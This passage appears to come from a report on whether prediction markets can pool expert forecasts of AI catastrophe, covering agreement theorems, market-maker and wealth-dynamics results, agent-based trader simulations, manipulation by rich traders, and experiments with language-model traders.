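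In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign an event the same probability if they start from the same prior, update it correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing any private evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. As *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* puts it, "people cannot agree to disagree". The participants in the tournament knew each other's forecasts and still disagreed, so they can't have met all of these conditions.

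Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how people come to agree. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two people who take turns announcing their probabilities and revising them. Suppose a number from 1 to 9 is picked at random, and Alice and Bob each forecast the probability that it is 3 or 4. Alice learns whether it is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or equal to 9. Each knows how the numbers are grouped for the other. The number is 1.

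- Alice knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces one third.
- Bob knows that it is between 1 and 4, so he announces one half.
- Alice learns from this that Bob's group is 1–4. This doesn't change her forecast, so she announces one third again.
- Bob reasons that if Alice's group were 4–6, she would now know that the number is 4 and would have announced 100%. Her group must be 1–3, so he announces one third too.

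Alice's second announcement changed Bob's mind even though it only repeated her first. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat conflicting forecasts for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. So an observer can't be sure that traders have stopped learning just because the price hasn't moved for a week.

### Evidence that both traders already have

The 10.5% figure depends on the two traders having found separate evidence. Suppose instead that both had read the same report, which justified multiplying the odds by 3.8, and that the superforecaster had no other evidence but the expert did. She would know everything he knows, so the correct pooled estimate would be her 3%. If she also adjusted her forecast for his belief, she would count the report twice.

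If whatever else each trader knows is independent given the true answer, the general rule is to multiply their odds together and divide by the odds they would both give on their shared evidence alone. The same two beliefs then support very different conclusions:

| Probability on shared evidence alone | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.38% | 3% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
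| 3% | 0.38% |
| 5% | 0.22% |

If the shared evidence supports 1%, he has found reassuring evidence and she has found worrying evidence, so the two largely cancel out and the answer lies between their beliefs. If it supports 5%, both have found reassuring evidence, so the answer is below both their beliefs. You can't tell from the price which row of the table applies.

Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, observes that experts themselves may not be able to tell which part of their belief comes from private information. Many AI risk forecasters have read the same few arguments and the same earlier surveys, so their information probably overlaps a lot.

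Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show that the probability experts agree on can depend greatly on how much they assume their information overlaps. In their example, three hypotheses are equally likely at first. One expert learns that the second is false and another learns that the third is false, so each gives the first a probability of one half, although together they know enough to prove it. If they exchange only probabilities, they will reach 100% only if they assume that they have ruled out different hypotheses. If they assume that their information comes from a single source, they will stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they will agree on 69%.

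### Contracts that can hide what traders know

Sometimes traders can learn nothing from each other's forecasts, even when their evidence doesn't overlap. In the earlier example of a contract on whether Alice's and Bob's coins differ, each trader knows how one coin landed, but the price stays at 50 cents whatever the results, so nobody can infer anything from it. A contract on whether exactly one of two rival companies has developed a dangerous technology could work the same way if one insider from each company traded it.

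Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, found the condition that distinguishes such contracts from those whose prices settle on what the traders jointly believe. He calls a contract non-separable if, for some prior, all traders would expect the same value whatever each had seen, even though the true value might be different. All other contracts are separable. If a finite number of traders share a prior and can trade for an unlimited number of rounds, the price of a separable contract approaches the value that their pooled information supports in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no trader could gain by changing strategy alone. For a non-separable contract, the price fails to approach that value in at least one equilibrium under at least one prior.

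In his argument for the separable case, he imagines an outsider who watches every trade and updates her beliefs, which must eventually settle. If she were still unsure of the contract's value at that point, separability would guarantee some trader a worthwhile expected profit from moving the price. A trader who wants to make money wouldn't pass up that profit forever, so the outsider can't still be unsure.

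Contracts whose value rises with the sum of the traders' signals are separable. The extinction contract meets this condition when the traders' evidence is independent, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In theory, the superforecaster and the expert should therefore reach 10.5%, provided each knows the prior and what kind of evidence the other might have.

Failures like the coin example require an exact coincidence. If Alice's coin had a 51% chance of landing heads, Bob would value the contract at 51 cents after seeing tails and at 49 cents after seeing heads. Alice could infer Bob's result from his valuation and would then know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis likewise found that people who exchange only probabilities almost always reach the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence. On a real exchange, though, trades made for other reasons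 could easily hide a 2-cent difference.

Small changes in what traders know can also make a separable contract non-separable. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that the price of nearly every contract settles on the traders' joint belief if they can buy additional information cheaply enough. This is encouraging for questions that traders can research, but less so when the missing evidence doesn't exist yet.

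The traders in Ostrovsky's model also have precise beliefs. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who have only a rough idea of the probabilities and dislike that uncertainty. With such traders, the price of even a separable contract can fail to settle on what they jointly believe, and the market maker's opening price can affect how much information the final price includes. An experiment confirmed both effects. People who forecast AI catastrophe probably resemble these traders more than Ostrovsky's.

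Traders may have reasons to delay revealing what they know, even when the price will eventually be right. In one of Ban's examples, an expert receives a clue on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. Anyone who sees two different clues can calculate the answer exactly. If the expert reveals her first clue on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that everyone will know the answer on Monday. If she says nothing, there is a 75% chance that she can announce the answer herself on Tuesday and earn the reward. Under the LMSR, traders whose signals are independent given the outcome have no such reason to wait, so this problem doesn't arise in the extinction example either.

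Traders may find it too hard to infer each other's information from prices. Osipov and Osipov describe an experiment in which participants traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each person's information was private and others could learn about it only through prices, the market failed to combine it in half the cases. When all the information was public, the final price was right every time.

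### When wealth follows accuracy

Traders who never learn from each other can still produce a good forecast if they trade many contracts and those who forecast badly lose their money. Beygelzimer and colleagues studied this with Kelly bettors, who stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. This strategy maximises logarithmic utility, so the price is again the wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs.

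Each trader's wealth is multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Bayes' rule would multiply the probability that each trader is the correct one by the same factor, with their share of the money as the starting probability. The shift in wealth changes the price even if no trader changes their mind.

Extinction can't be observed repeatedly, so suppose that the superforecaster and the expert instead trade a hundred contracts on smaller AI incidents. They start with $100 each. He puts the probability of an incident at 0.38% for each contract, and she puts it at 3%. After the first contract expires without an incident, he has $101.33, she has $98.67, and the next price is 1.67%. If none of the hundred contracts has an incident, he ends up with 93% of the money and the price is 0.55%. If there is one incident, he ends up with only 64% and the price is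 1.3%. A hundred outcomes may therefore be too few to show who is right about rare events.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound on the market's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a thousand equally rich traders, the bound is about 6.9. The bound doesn't grow with the number of contracts, so the market's average disadvantage per contract shrinks towards zero.

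In one simulation, 100 Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1 bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 50%. The price closely followed the share of past rounds in which the event had happened. When each trader staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more spread out, and the price kept moving up and down with recent results.

The guarantee requires traders to bet by the Kelly rule and carry their winnings and losses from one contract to the next. A rich newcomer with poor judgement could undo years of learning. The guarantee is also only relative to the best trader present, so the price may still be inaccurate if everyone forecasts badly.

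*Mathematical models of prediction markets* (Zhitlukhin, Badulina and Shatilovich, 2025) drops the assumption about utility. If one trader always forecasts correctly and keeps betting at least some minimum share of her wealth, the price converges to the true probabilities however the others bet. If nobody is always right, the price either converges to the best available forecast or improves on it, for example when one trader's forecasts are consistently too high and another's too low. The proof assumes that the true probabilities never get arbitrarily close to zero.

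These results all concern contracts that pay out one after another, and they show that money will move to the people who forecast those contracts well. This shift of money would improve a price on extinction only if the same people were also better at forecasting extinction, and the tournament's results give little reason to expect that.

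## How does a simulated market of rule-based traders work, and does it converge?

In each round of a simulated market, every trader forms a belief and places an order, and the program then matches the orders and updates the price and each trader's money. With rule-based traders, the researcher writes every step as an equation or a random draw. This makes it easy to trace why the market converged, but the rules may have made convergence inevitable.

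### Traders who choose prices at random

The simplest rule-based traders have no strategy. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a laboratory market with "zero-intelligence traders", programs that submitted random bids and offers in a continuous double auction. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost.

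That restriction was enough to bring the market's allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that traders realise, close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and doesn't depend on the traders' intelligence, motivation or learning.

An efficient market can still have a poor price. Suppose a good is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $6. They gain $4 between them by trading, whether the price is $6.10 or $9.90. Either price is fine if the aim is to get goods to the people who value them most, but a price used as a forecast needs to be accurate.

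Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* disputes Gode and Sunder's further claim that prices in these markets converge. In Gjerstad and Shachat's simulations of Gode and Sunder's model, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with human traders. The range of the random traders' prices tended to narrow during each period but widened again when the next one began. A program that used past bids and offers to learn which prices others would accept had a median of 1.74, almost the same as the humans.

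Gjerstad and Shachat also object to calling the restriction a market rule. An exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because that value is private. The restriction therefore describes a trader who refuses to trade at a loss, which is a basic form of rationality. Programs without the restriction did not reach efficient outcomes, so the auction's structure alone can't explain the efficiency of programs with it.

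In *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, Othman (2008) gave each trader a fixed belief about how likely an event is. On its turn, a trader chooses at random whether to buy or sell. A buyer bids a random price between zero and its belief, and a seller asks for a random price between its belief and $1. Traders don't look at the current price or remember earlier trades. Othman accepts that restricting prices this way amounts to a little intelligence, but still finds such traders useful.

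Othman studied millions of simulated trades and found a formula for the distribution of trade prices. For any price *x*, let *A* be the share of sellers' offers at or below *x*, and let *B* be the share of buyers' bids above *x*. If bids and offers are equally common and the order book is emptied after each trade, the share of trades at or below *x* is *A*/(*A* + *B*).

The formula holds because no trade can happen until one of these two kinds of order arrives. Before then, every bid is at or below *x* and every offer is above it. If the first to arrive is an offer at or below *x*, the next trade must be at *x* or less. If it is a bid above *x*, the next trade must be above *x*.

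In a market where half the traders hold the superforecasters' belief from the 2022 tournament, 0.38%, and half hold the experts' 3%, the mean belief is 1.69%, but the formula gives an average price of about 2.8 cents. A trader with the lower belief offers to sell at a random price between 0.38 cents and $1, so only about one in 38 of its offers is below 3 cents. By the time such an offer arrives, many bids are usually waiting, and the best is close to 3 cents. The price is high only because the random offers range up to $1.

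Othman reports that prices in his model closely resembled those in studies of real markets, which he takes as evidence against the theory that a few expert traders keep prices accurate. But he defines the event's "objective probability" as the traders' mean belief, so his model can show how the price relates to their beliefs but not whether either is close to the truth.

### Beliefs from real forecasters

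A simulation can use real people's forecasts as its traders' beliefs instead of inventing them. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) used forecasts from the American football contest that Wolfers and Zitzewitz had also studied. The data covered 1,319 games over five seasons, with 625 contestants in the first season and 2,231 in the last. The paper calls the contestants experts, although anyone could enter.

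Each contestant became a simulated trader with logarithmic utility. The trader's initial belief for each game was the probability the contestant had stated. The program calculated the price at which supply equalled demand, with each trader's belief moving halfway from its initial value to that price. After the game, the winners collected from the losers, and all traders carried their money into the next game.

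The price is the wealth-weighted mean belief, so it stays the same in any one game when all traders move halfway towards it. The move halves their bets, so money shifts more slowly towards those who forecast well. Dani and colleagues warn that a trader who states 0% or 100% will bet everything and be eliminated if wrong, but under the halfway rule such a trader should lose only half its money.

The contest awarded 100 − 400(*p* − *y*)² points for each game, where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% earns nothing, and a confident mistake can cost 300 points. Dani and colleagues scored the simulated market's prices in the same way:

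| Season | Simulated market | Simple average | Variance method | Best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,090 | 2,561 | 2,979 | 3,185 |
| 2001 | 2,482 | 2,574 | 2,660 | 3,445 |
| 2002 | 2,381 | 2,562 | 2,627 | 3,339 |
| 2003 | 3,397 | 3,298 | 3,498 | 4,218 |
| 2004 | 3,203 | 3,371 | 3,456 | 3,747 |

The market beat the simple average of the contestants' forecasts in two of the five seasons, 2000 and 2003. Over all five, its advantage was tiny. It scored 14,553 points to the average's 14,366, which corresponds to Brier scores of about 0.2224 and 0.2228.

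The Variance method did better than both overall. It assumes that each contestant's forecasts are scattered around the true probabilities, some more widely than others. It starts with the plain average, measures how far each contestant tends to be from it, and gives more weight to those who stay close. It then repeats the calculation with the new weights. This method makes no direct use of the results of earlier games, whereas in the market those results determine who has the most money.

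The simple average was hard to beat even though most contestants were poor forecasters. The median contestant had a negative score every season and would have done better by answering 50% every time. Many contestants often picked the right team but were far too confident. Averaging cancelled out much of this overconfidence. Even the average forecast of contestants who finished below zero scored between 1,763 and 2,717 points a season.

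In this simulation, the program solves for the price directly, so the price converges by construction. The price's accuracy is an empirical finding, because the beliefs came from people and the outcomes from real games. The result gives someone with a set of expert forecasts little reason to simulate a market, since a plain average was about as accurate and a different formula was more accurate.

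### Traders who copy their richest neighbour

A market might also change what people believe about the causes of an event. *Betting and Belief* (Nay, Van der Linden and Gilligan, 2018) simulated a market on global temperature to test whether betting could bring people to agree about climate change. Half the traders initially believed that carbon dioxide drives warming, and the other half believed that the sun does.

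Each group had a simple model in which temperature equals a constant times the driving factor, plus random noise:

*T*(*t*) = *βF*(*t*) + *ε*

For the first group, *F* was the logarithm of the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. For the second, it was the sun's brightness, averaged over the 11-year sunspot cycle. Part of the noise *ε* carried over from one year to the next, as real temperature variations do. Nay and colleagues estimated both models from temperatures between 1880 and 2014, then used one of them to generate future temperatures. The traders didn't know which one.

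The contracts covered different ranges of temperature. Each one paid a single unit of the market's currency if the temperature six years later fell within its range. The simulation repeated these steps every year:

1. Each trader used the new temperature to re-estimate the constant *β* and the noise in its own model.
2. It calculated the probability of each temperature range at the end of the six years. This was the most it would pay for the contract on that range, and the least it would accept.
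3. It picked a random contract to buy and, if it owned any, a random one to sell. It then set a random buying price below its valuation and a random selling price above it.
4. Traders came to the market in random order, and the order book matched each new order with the best earlier one. The program cancelled any orders left at the end of the year.

Suppose a carbon trader gives a temperature range a 40% chance, and a solar trader gives it 15%. If the solar trader offers to sell at 0.20 and the carbon trader bids 0.30, they trade, and the carbon trader gains if the temperature falls in that range. These are zero-intelligence traders, but Nay and colleagues limited how far their prices could be from their valuations. A seller never asked for more than twice its valuation, which avoids the very high offers in Othman's model.

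At the end of the six years, the winning contracts paid out, and each trader compared its wealth with its richest neighbour's in a social network. If the neighbour had more money, the trader might adopt the neighbour's model of the climate. Then the next six-year contract began.

Nay and colleagues drew 500 sets of parameters at random and ran the simulation ten times with each. The parameters included the number of traders (50 to 250), the number of links between them, and how segregated the network was by initial belief. In networks with little segregation, the share of traders who held the true model rose from 50% to 75% in about 12 years, or two contracts. In highly segregated networks, the same rise took 18 to 24 years, because many traders had no neighbours with the other belief.

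More links between traders sped up agreement. More aggressive pricing did too, possibly because it brought larger profits to traders with the right model. Agreement also came faster when carbon dioxide was the true cause. The carbon model fits past temperatures more closely, so the future temperatures it generated were less noisy, and traders could more easily tell which model was right.

Having more traders slowed agreement, and Nay and colleagues couldn't explain why. They list the number of links as a total for the whole network, so adding traders may have left each with fewer links, which could explain the slowdown. But elsewhere they say the slowdown occurs even when the number of links per trader is fixed.

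Their paper is also inconsistent about its ideology parameter. The text describes traders with high ideology as reluctant to change their minds, but the formal definition makes ideology the probability that a trader adopts a richer neighbour's model, so traders with high ideology would change their minds most easily.

The reported speeds fit the verbal description better. In a run in the middle of the range, each trader's ideology is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Under the formal definition, at most about 71% of traders in that run would be expected to hold the true model after two contracts, even if every trader with the wrong model always had a richer neighbour with the right one. Under the verbal description, where the chance of copying is 1 minus ideology, the limit is about 96%, and 75% is easy to reach.

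#### Agreement on the wrong cause

Nay and colleagues also ran the market on historical temperatures, with betting from 1931 to 2014. The traders converged on the solar model until the early 1970s, then began to move towards the carbon model. Nay and colleagues consider this reasonable, because greenhouse gases did not begin to dominate natural variations in the climate until about the 1970s, and the temperature record did not clearly show human influence until the 1990s.

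The traders may have responded sensibly to the evidence they had, but for about 40 years they were converging on the wrong explanation. Someone watching the market in 1965 would have seen growing agreement and might have concluded that the question was nearly settled. The same could happen with a danger from AI that produces little evidence until systems become much more capable. Traders who expected no disaster would win contract after contract, and others would copy them.

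The carbon model spreads through the network by imitation. Traders copy only neighbours who are richer, and they don't examine the other model's forecasts or infer anything from the price. In the runs on future temperatures, one of the two models is true, and half the traders hold it from the start. These traders tend to make money at the others' expense, because the contracts pay out according to their model. A drift towards the true model is therefore largely built into the simulation, but how long it takes and how much a segregated network delays it are results of the runs.

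Nay and colleagues have no run without a market to compare these results with, because their simulated traders can change their minds about the cause of warming only through the market. They note that these traders came to agree on the carbon model, while real people, who have no such market, have not. But the simulated traders also copy the climate beliefs of their richest acquaintance, which real people don't do. A better comparison would be a simulation without betting, in which traders publish forecasts and copy the neighbour with the best record. If they agreed just as quickly, the market's only contribution would have been to track whose forecasts were best.

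### Traders who receive a noisy signal of the truth

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, built a simulated election market to test how far one rich trader with a mistaken belief could move the price. Each trader receives a new signal at every step rather than copying the others. The signals are centred on a true value between 0 and 1 that moves randomly over time. Smart and colleagues count the price as accurate when it is close to this value.

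The paper describes the true value as both the election outcome and public opinion, which are different things. A candidate with 55% support the day before an election is very likely to win, so a $1 contract on her victory should cost much more than 55 cents. The model can test whether a price can follow a changing value, but it doesn't show how traders turn opinion polls into a probability.

A trader with belief *V* who receives signal *M* forms a new belief:

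*V*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *s*)(*M* − *b*) + *sV*

Here *s* is the trader's stubbornness, which averages 0.3 by default, and *b* is a constant bias, usually zero. The signal is the true value plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 − *e*, where *e* is the trader's expertise. At the average expertise of 0.9, the variance is 0.1, so a typical signal is off by about 32 percentage points. The program sets any belief below 0 to 0 and any belief above 1 to 1.

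The price *m* responds to the balance of orders:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *m* + *λD*/*K*

*D* is the number of contracts traders want to buy minus the number they want to sell, *K* is the total number in all orders, and *λ* is the largest possible change in one step.

Suppose the price is 50 cents, and a trader with $550 and logarithmic utility believes the probability is 60%. She wants 550 × 0.1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 220 contracts, which cost $110. If traders together want to buy 6,000 contracts and sell 4,000, *D*/*K* is 0.2. With *λ* at 5 cents, the price rises by 1 cent to 51. If the trader's next signal is 40%, her belief falls to 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%, which is below the price, so she wants to sell.

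The market kept roughly the same accuracy across most settings. The spread of traders' budgets and their attitudes to risk made little difference, and stubbornness seriously reduced accuracy only when its average exceeded 0.8. Above that level, traders largely ignored new information, and the price stopped tracking the true value.

This stability is a modest achievement, because the traders' signals are independent and centred on the truth. With 100 traders and a true value near 50%, their average signal is typically off by only about 3 percentage points. Simply averaging the signals would give a good estimate, so the market only has to preserve information the traders already have. When Smart and colleagues gave all the traders a bias in the same direction, the price became less accurate as the bias grew.

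Experts on AI risk may well share such a bias, but a simulation excludes it when each expert receives an independent signal centred on the truth.

#### How far a rich trader moves the price

The model is more informative about rich traders because its rules don't directly set how large an effect those traders have. Smart and colleagues added one rich trader, or "whale", to a market of 100 well-informed ones. The whale always valued the contract at 60 cents, although the contract's expected true value was 50 cents. The whale caused a meaningful error only when it held about 40% of the market's money, or roughly 67 times the average of the other traders.

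They also derived the error in the settled price. If the whale holds a share *ρ* of the money and overvalues the contract by Δ, the price is too high by *ρ*Δ. For example, a whale that holds 40% of the money and overvalues the contract by 10 cents raises the price by 4 cents. The settled price is still the wealth-weighted mean, but one trader's weight is much larger than the others'.

Smart and colleagues describe the distortion as temporary, but their formula gives an error that lasts as long as the whale keeps the same belief and the same share of the money. A whale that keeps buying overpriced contracts will eventually run out of cash to push the price, and the other traders should profit when the contract pays out if their forecast was correct. In the simulation, the median return of well-informed traders rose when a whale was present. But if a contract pays out decades later, a patient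 whale might not face its losses for a very long time.

The error can last longer if other traders follow the price, which Smart and colleagues call herding. In their model, each trader gives weight *h* to the current price and 1 − *h* to the belief it would otherwise have. In simulations with a whale that held 30% of the money, small and moderate values of *h* had little effect on how fast the price recovered. When *h* was 1, the price recovered more slowly and sometimes oscillated.

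Their equations suggest that even moderate herding can substantially slow the price's recovery from a single shock. If stubbornness is 0.3 and the price moves a tenth of the way towards the traders' mean belief at each step, the error would eventually halve every 7 steps without herding. Halving takes about 18 steps when *h* is 0.5, and about 40 when *h* is 0.75. When *h* is 1, traders ignore their signals, and the error never fully disappears because nothing connects the price to the truth.

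### Why small probabilities cause trouble

The numbers from the election market don't apply directly to an event with a probability of 3%. With the default settings, the mean squared difference between the price and the true value was about 0.05, a typical error of around 22 cents. Smart and colleagues consider errors of roughly this size realistic because real election prices have differed from a leading forecast by similar amounts. But a price that can easily be off by 22 cents can't distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.3% risk.

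More noise-free signals would reduce these errors, but the simulation also has a bias that adding traders would not remove. Suppose the true value is 3%, the signal has a variance of 0.1, and the traders have no stubbornness, so each believes its latest signal. About 46% of signals fall below zero, and the program raises these to zero but leaves signals that are too high unchanged. The mean belief is therefore about 14%, nearly five times the true value. With stubbornness at the default of 0.3, it is still about 12%.

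If the true value were 0.3% instead, the mean belief without stubbornness would be about 13%. A tenfold difference in the risk would change the traders' average by little more than one percentage point, and an official looking at the market would conclude that the danger was serious in both cases.

A better method is to add the noise to the logarithm of the odds. Odds can be any positive number, so their logarithm can be any number, and the program never has to cut off a belief at zero. A probability of 3% has log-odds of about −3.48. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of traders will have beliefs between 1.1% and 7.8%, and the median will be 3%.

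| True probability | Mean belief, noise added to the probability | Mean belief, noise added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.3% | 12.8% | 0.49% |

The mean belief is still somewhat too high with log-odds, because a trader who overestimates by a factor of three raises the mean more than one who underestimates by the same factor lowers it. This error would disappear if the market produced a geometric mean of the odds, as it can when traders have exponential utility. The choice of utility is therefore important for rare events, though it hardly matters near 50%.

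Small probabilities also make it much easier for a whale to raise the price. In the election market, a whale needed 40% of the money because its valuation was only 10 cents too high. Suppose the true value is 3 cents and a whale with 10% of the money thinks the contract is worth 50 cents. By the same formula, the price rises to 7.7 cents, more than double the true value. A whale with the same share of the money who thinks the event is impossible lowers the price only to 2.7 cents. Someone who wanted to make AI look dangerous would therefore need far less money to distort this market than someone who wanted to make it look safe.

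There seems to be no published simulation in which traders bet on AI risk. Dani and colleagues' method would be the easiest of those above to adapt, because it takes the traders' beliefs from real forecasts and doesn't need an invented signal of the truth. In a rough version, 89 traders could hold the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction and 80 could hold the median expert's 3%. If they all had logarithmic utility and equal budgets, the price of a $1 contract would be 1.62 cents, the average of their beliefs. The simulation couldn't improve on that average, because no money would change hands between the two groups until the contract paid out or expired.

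## Do markets of language-model traders pool what each one knows?

The 169 traders in that rough version never learn from each other, because their equations give them no way to account for why another trader would pay 3 cents. Language-model traders can in principle read a report and infer from another trader's repeated buying what evidence that trader might have. The price could then reflect their combined evidence instead of an average of their beliefs.

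In return, the researcher gives up control over the traders' beliefs. She can only write a prompt and see what the model does, and a different model or wording may change the result.

### How the market runs

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 4,076 of these markets. In each one, three traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed 1 million, and each fact had a 50% chance of being true. No trader knew all three, but together they always knew enough to work out the answer.

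Each trader started with £1,000 and traded in a fixed order with an LMSR market maker, whose opening price was 30, 50 or 70 pence. A language model has no memory between calls, so the program wrote a new prompt for every turn. The prompt contained the rules, the trader's private clue, its holdings, and all earlier trades and comments. The program also calculated and listed how far purchases of various sizes would move the price. The model replied with an order to buy, sell or hold, and a private note to itself for later turns. In half the markets, the model could also post a public comment.

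Suppose the price is 50 pence and a trader thinks the contract has a 75% chance of paying £1. It can buy about 110 contracts for £69, stopping when its purchases have raised the price to 75 pence. The next trader sees that price and may be able to infer the first trader's clue.

Galanis used four versions of the puzzle. In the easy one, each trader knows one fact, and the contract pays if at least two of the facts are true. The first trader knows its fact is true, so it moves the price to 75 pence. It would have moved the price to 25 pence if the fact were false, so the second trader can tell that the first fact is true. The second trader knows its own fact is also true, so it buys until the price is £1.

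In the hardest version, each trader knows the other two traders' facts but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two facts are true. In reality all three are true, so it pays nothing. Each trader sees two true facts and has no direct evidence about the third, so the first two traders should both set the price at 50 pence. The third trader can then work out the answer:

- If facts 2 and 3 were both false, the first trader would have known that the contract couldn't pay and would have sold until the price was near zero. It stopped at 50 pence, so at least one of them is true.
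- If fact 3 were false, fact 2 would have to be true. The second trader, who knew facts 1 and 3, would have realised that exactly two facts were true and bought until the price was £1.
- The second trader left the price at 50 pence, so fact 3 must be true. All three facts are true, and the price should fall to zero.

A forecast that doesn't change can still reveal information, as in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's example. All four contracts are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem implies that fully rational traders would eventually bring the price to the right value in every version.

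### Which puzzles the models solved

In January 2026, Galanis tested eight models in twelve teams of three. Eight teams were three copies of one model, and four were mixed. In April he tested four teams made up of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The table shows how often the final price was within 10 pence of the correct price.

| Version | Contract pays if | True facts | Ideal price after each trade | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
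|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | All three | 75p, £1, £1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are true | First two | 25p, 50p, 0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true | All three | 25p, 50p, £1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | All three | 50p, 50p, 0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the medium version is weak evidence of pooling, because the price can reach zero without any trader inferring anything from the others. The third trader always trades last, and it knows the contract won't pay because its own fact is false. In the hard version, the last trader has to infer both of the other facts, and even the April teams succeeded only about half the time.

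Two thirds of the April markets in the hardest version ended near 50 pence, which is also the price a trader would choose if it understood its own clues and ignored everyone else's trades. The weaker January teams more often made the worse mistake of being confidently wrong. Across all twelve of those teams, 30.3% of the markets in this version ended within 10 pence of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% in April. However, the stronger models were no better at finding the right answer.

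People also struggle with this kind of reasoning. Galanis cites experiments in which most people could reason no more than two steps about what others know. The models seemed to have an advantage, because the hardest version is a well-known logic puzzle in a different form. Each of the January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading.

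Each version also had only one set of true facts, so a team that simply tended to buy could look accurate whenever the contract paid out. The weakest January teams' prices moved towards about 75 pence in both the hard version, where the right price was £1, and the hardest, where it was zero.

Across all the first January markets, the median squared error was 0.007, but the mean was 0.266. That mean is the market's Brier score, and it is slightly worse than the 0.25 that would result from leaving every price at 50 pence. The opening prices would have scored 0.274, so on average the traders' information hardly improved the forecast. The April teams scored much better, at 0.149.

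### Comments, instructions and feedback

Public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though three honest comments would give everyone the answer. A trader who wants to make money has a reason to keep its clue secret, and the models often did. They were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. A market could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, but the pattern appeared even when the prompt said there would be nine. The first two traders were no more open on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits.

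Telling the traders to plan ahead or giving them more rounds did not help either. The opening price made no difference on average, but in the hardest version, the least accurate markets had larger errors when the opening price was closer to the truth.

Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets in which the prompt summarised the results of the earlier ones, including the finding that public comments didn't affect accuracy. Accuracy did not improve, and the traders withheld or misstated their clues more often.

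More capable models reduced the average error, mostly because they produced fewer extremely inaccurate prices. Mixing models of different ability reduced errors only in the least accurate markets. The main experiment had only twelve teams, so some smaller effects may have gone undetected.

Anyone who controls all three traders can pool the clues more easily by putting them in one prompt. A market of language models is more useful when the people who hold the information won't share it directly. For example, employees of rival AI companies might each let a model trade on what they know. But those models would face a harder task than Galanis's traders, which were told exactly what kinds of clue the others could have and how likely each was.

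### Haggling and speculation

Language models also have trouble in simpler markets, where traders don't need to infer any facts. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a 1962 experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a good in a continuous double auction. Each trader had a private limit between $0.75 and $3.25, the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should accept. At $2.00, supply equals demand and six trades take place.

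Smith's human traders moved steadily towards $2.00, with the typical gap between their prices and that figure falling from 11.8% of it in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. Over ten runs with each model, the fifth-round gap averaged 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.4 was the slowest to trade. Its buyers and sellers kept improving their offers by one cent, and the round often ended before the offers met. They made between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round on average and realised only 36% to 67% of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder's random traders realised nearly all of the possible gains, though under somewhat different rules. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 91% in the last round, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test whether smaller models trade better.

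Small differences in a prompt may also have affected how the models traded. The market treated buyers and sellers symmetrically, and their instructions differed only in words such as "buy" and "sell". Yet over 90% of price improvements were one cent when GPT-5.4 mini was selling, while nearly 40% were more than 25 cents when it was buying. Struski and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that language models can stand in for people in a simulation.

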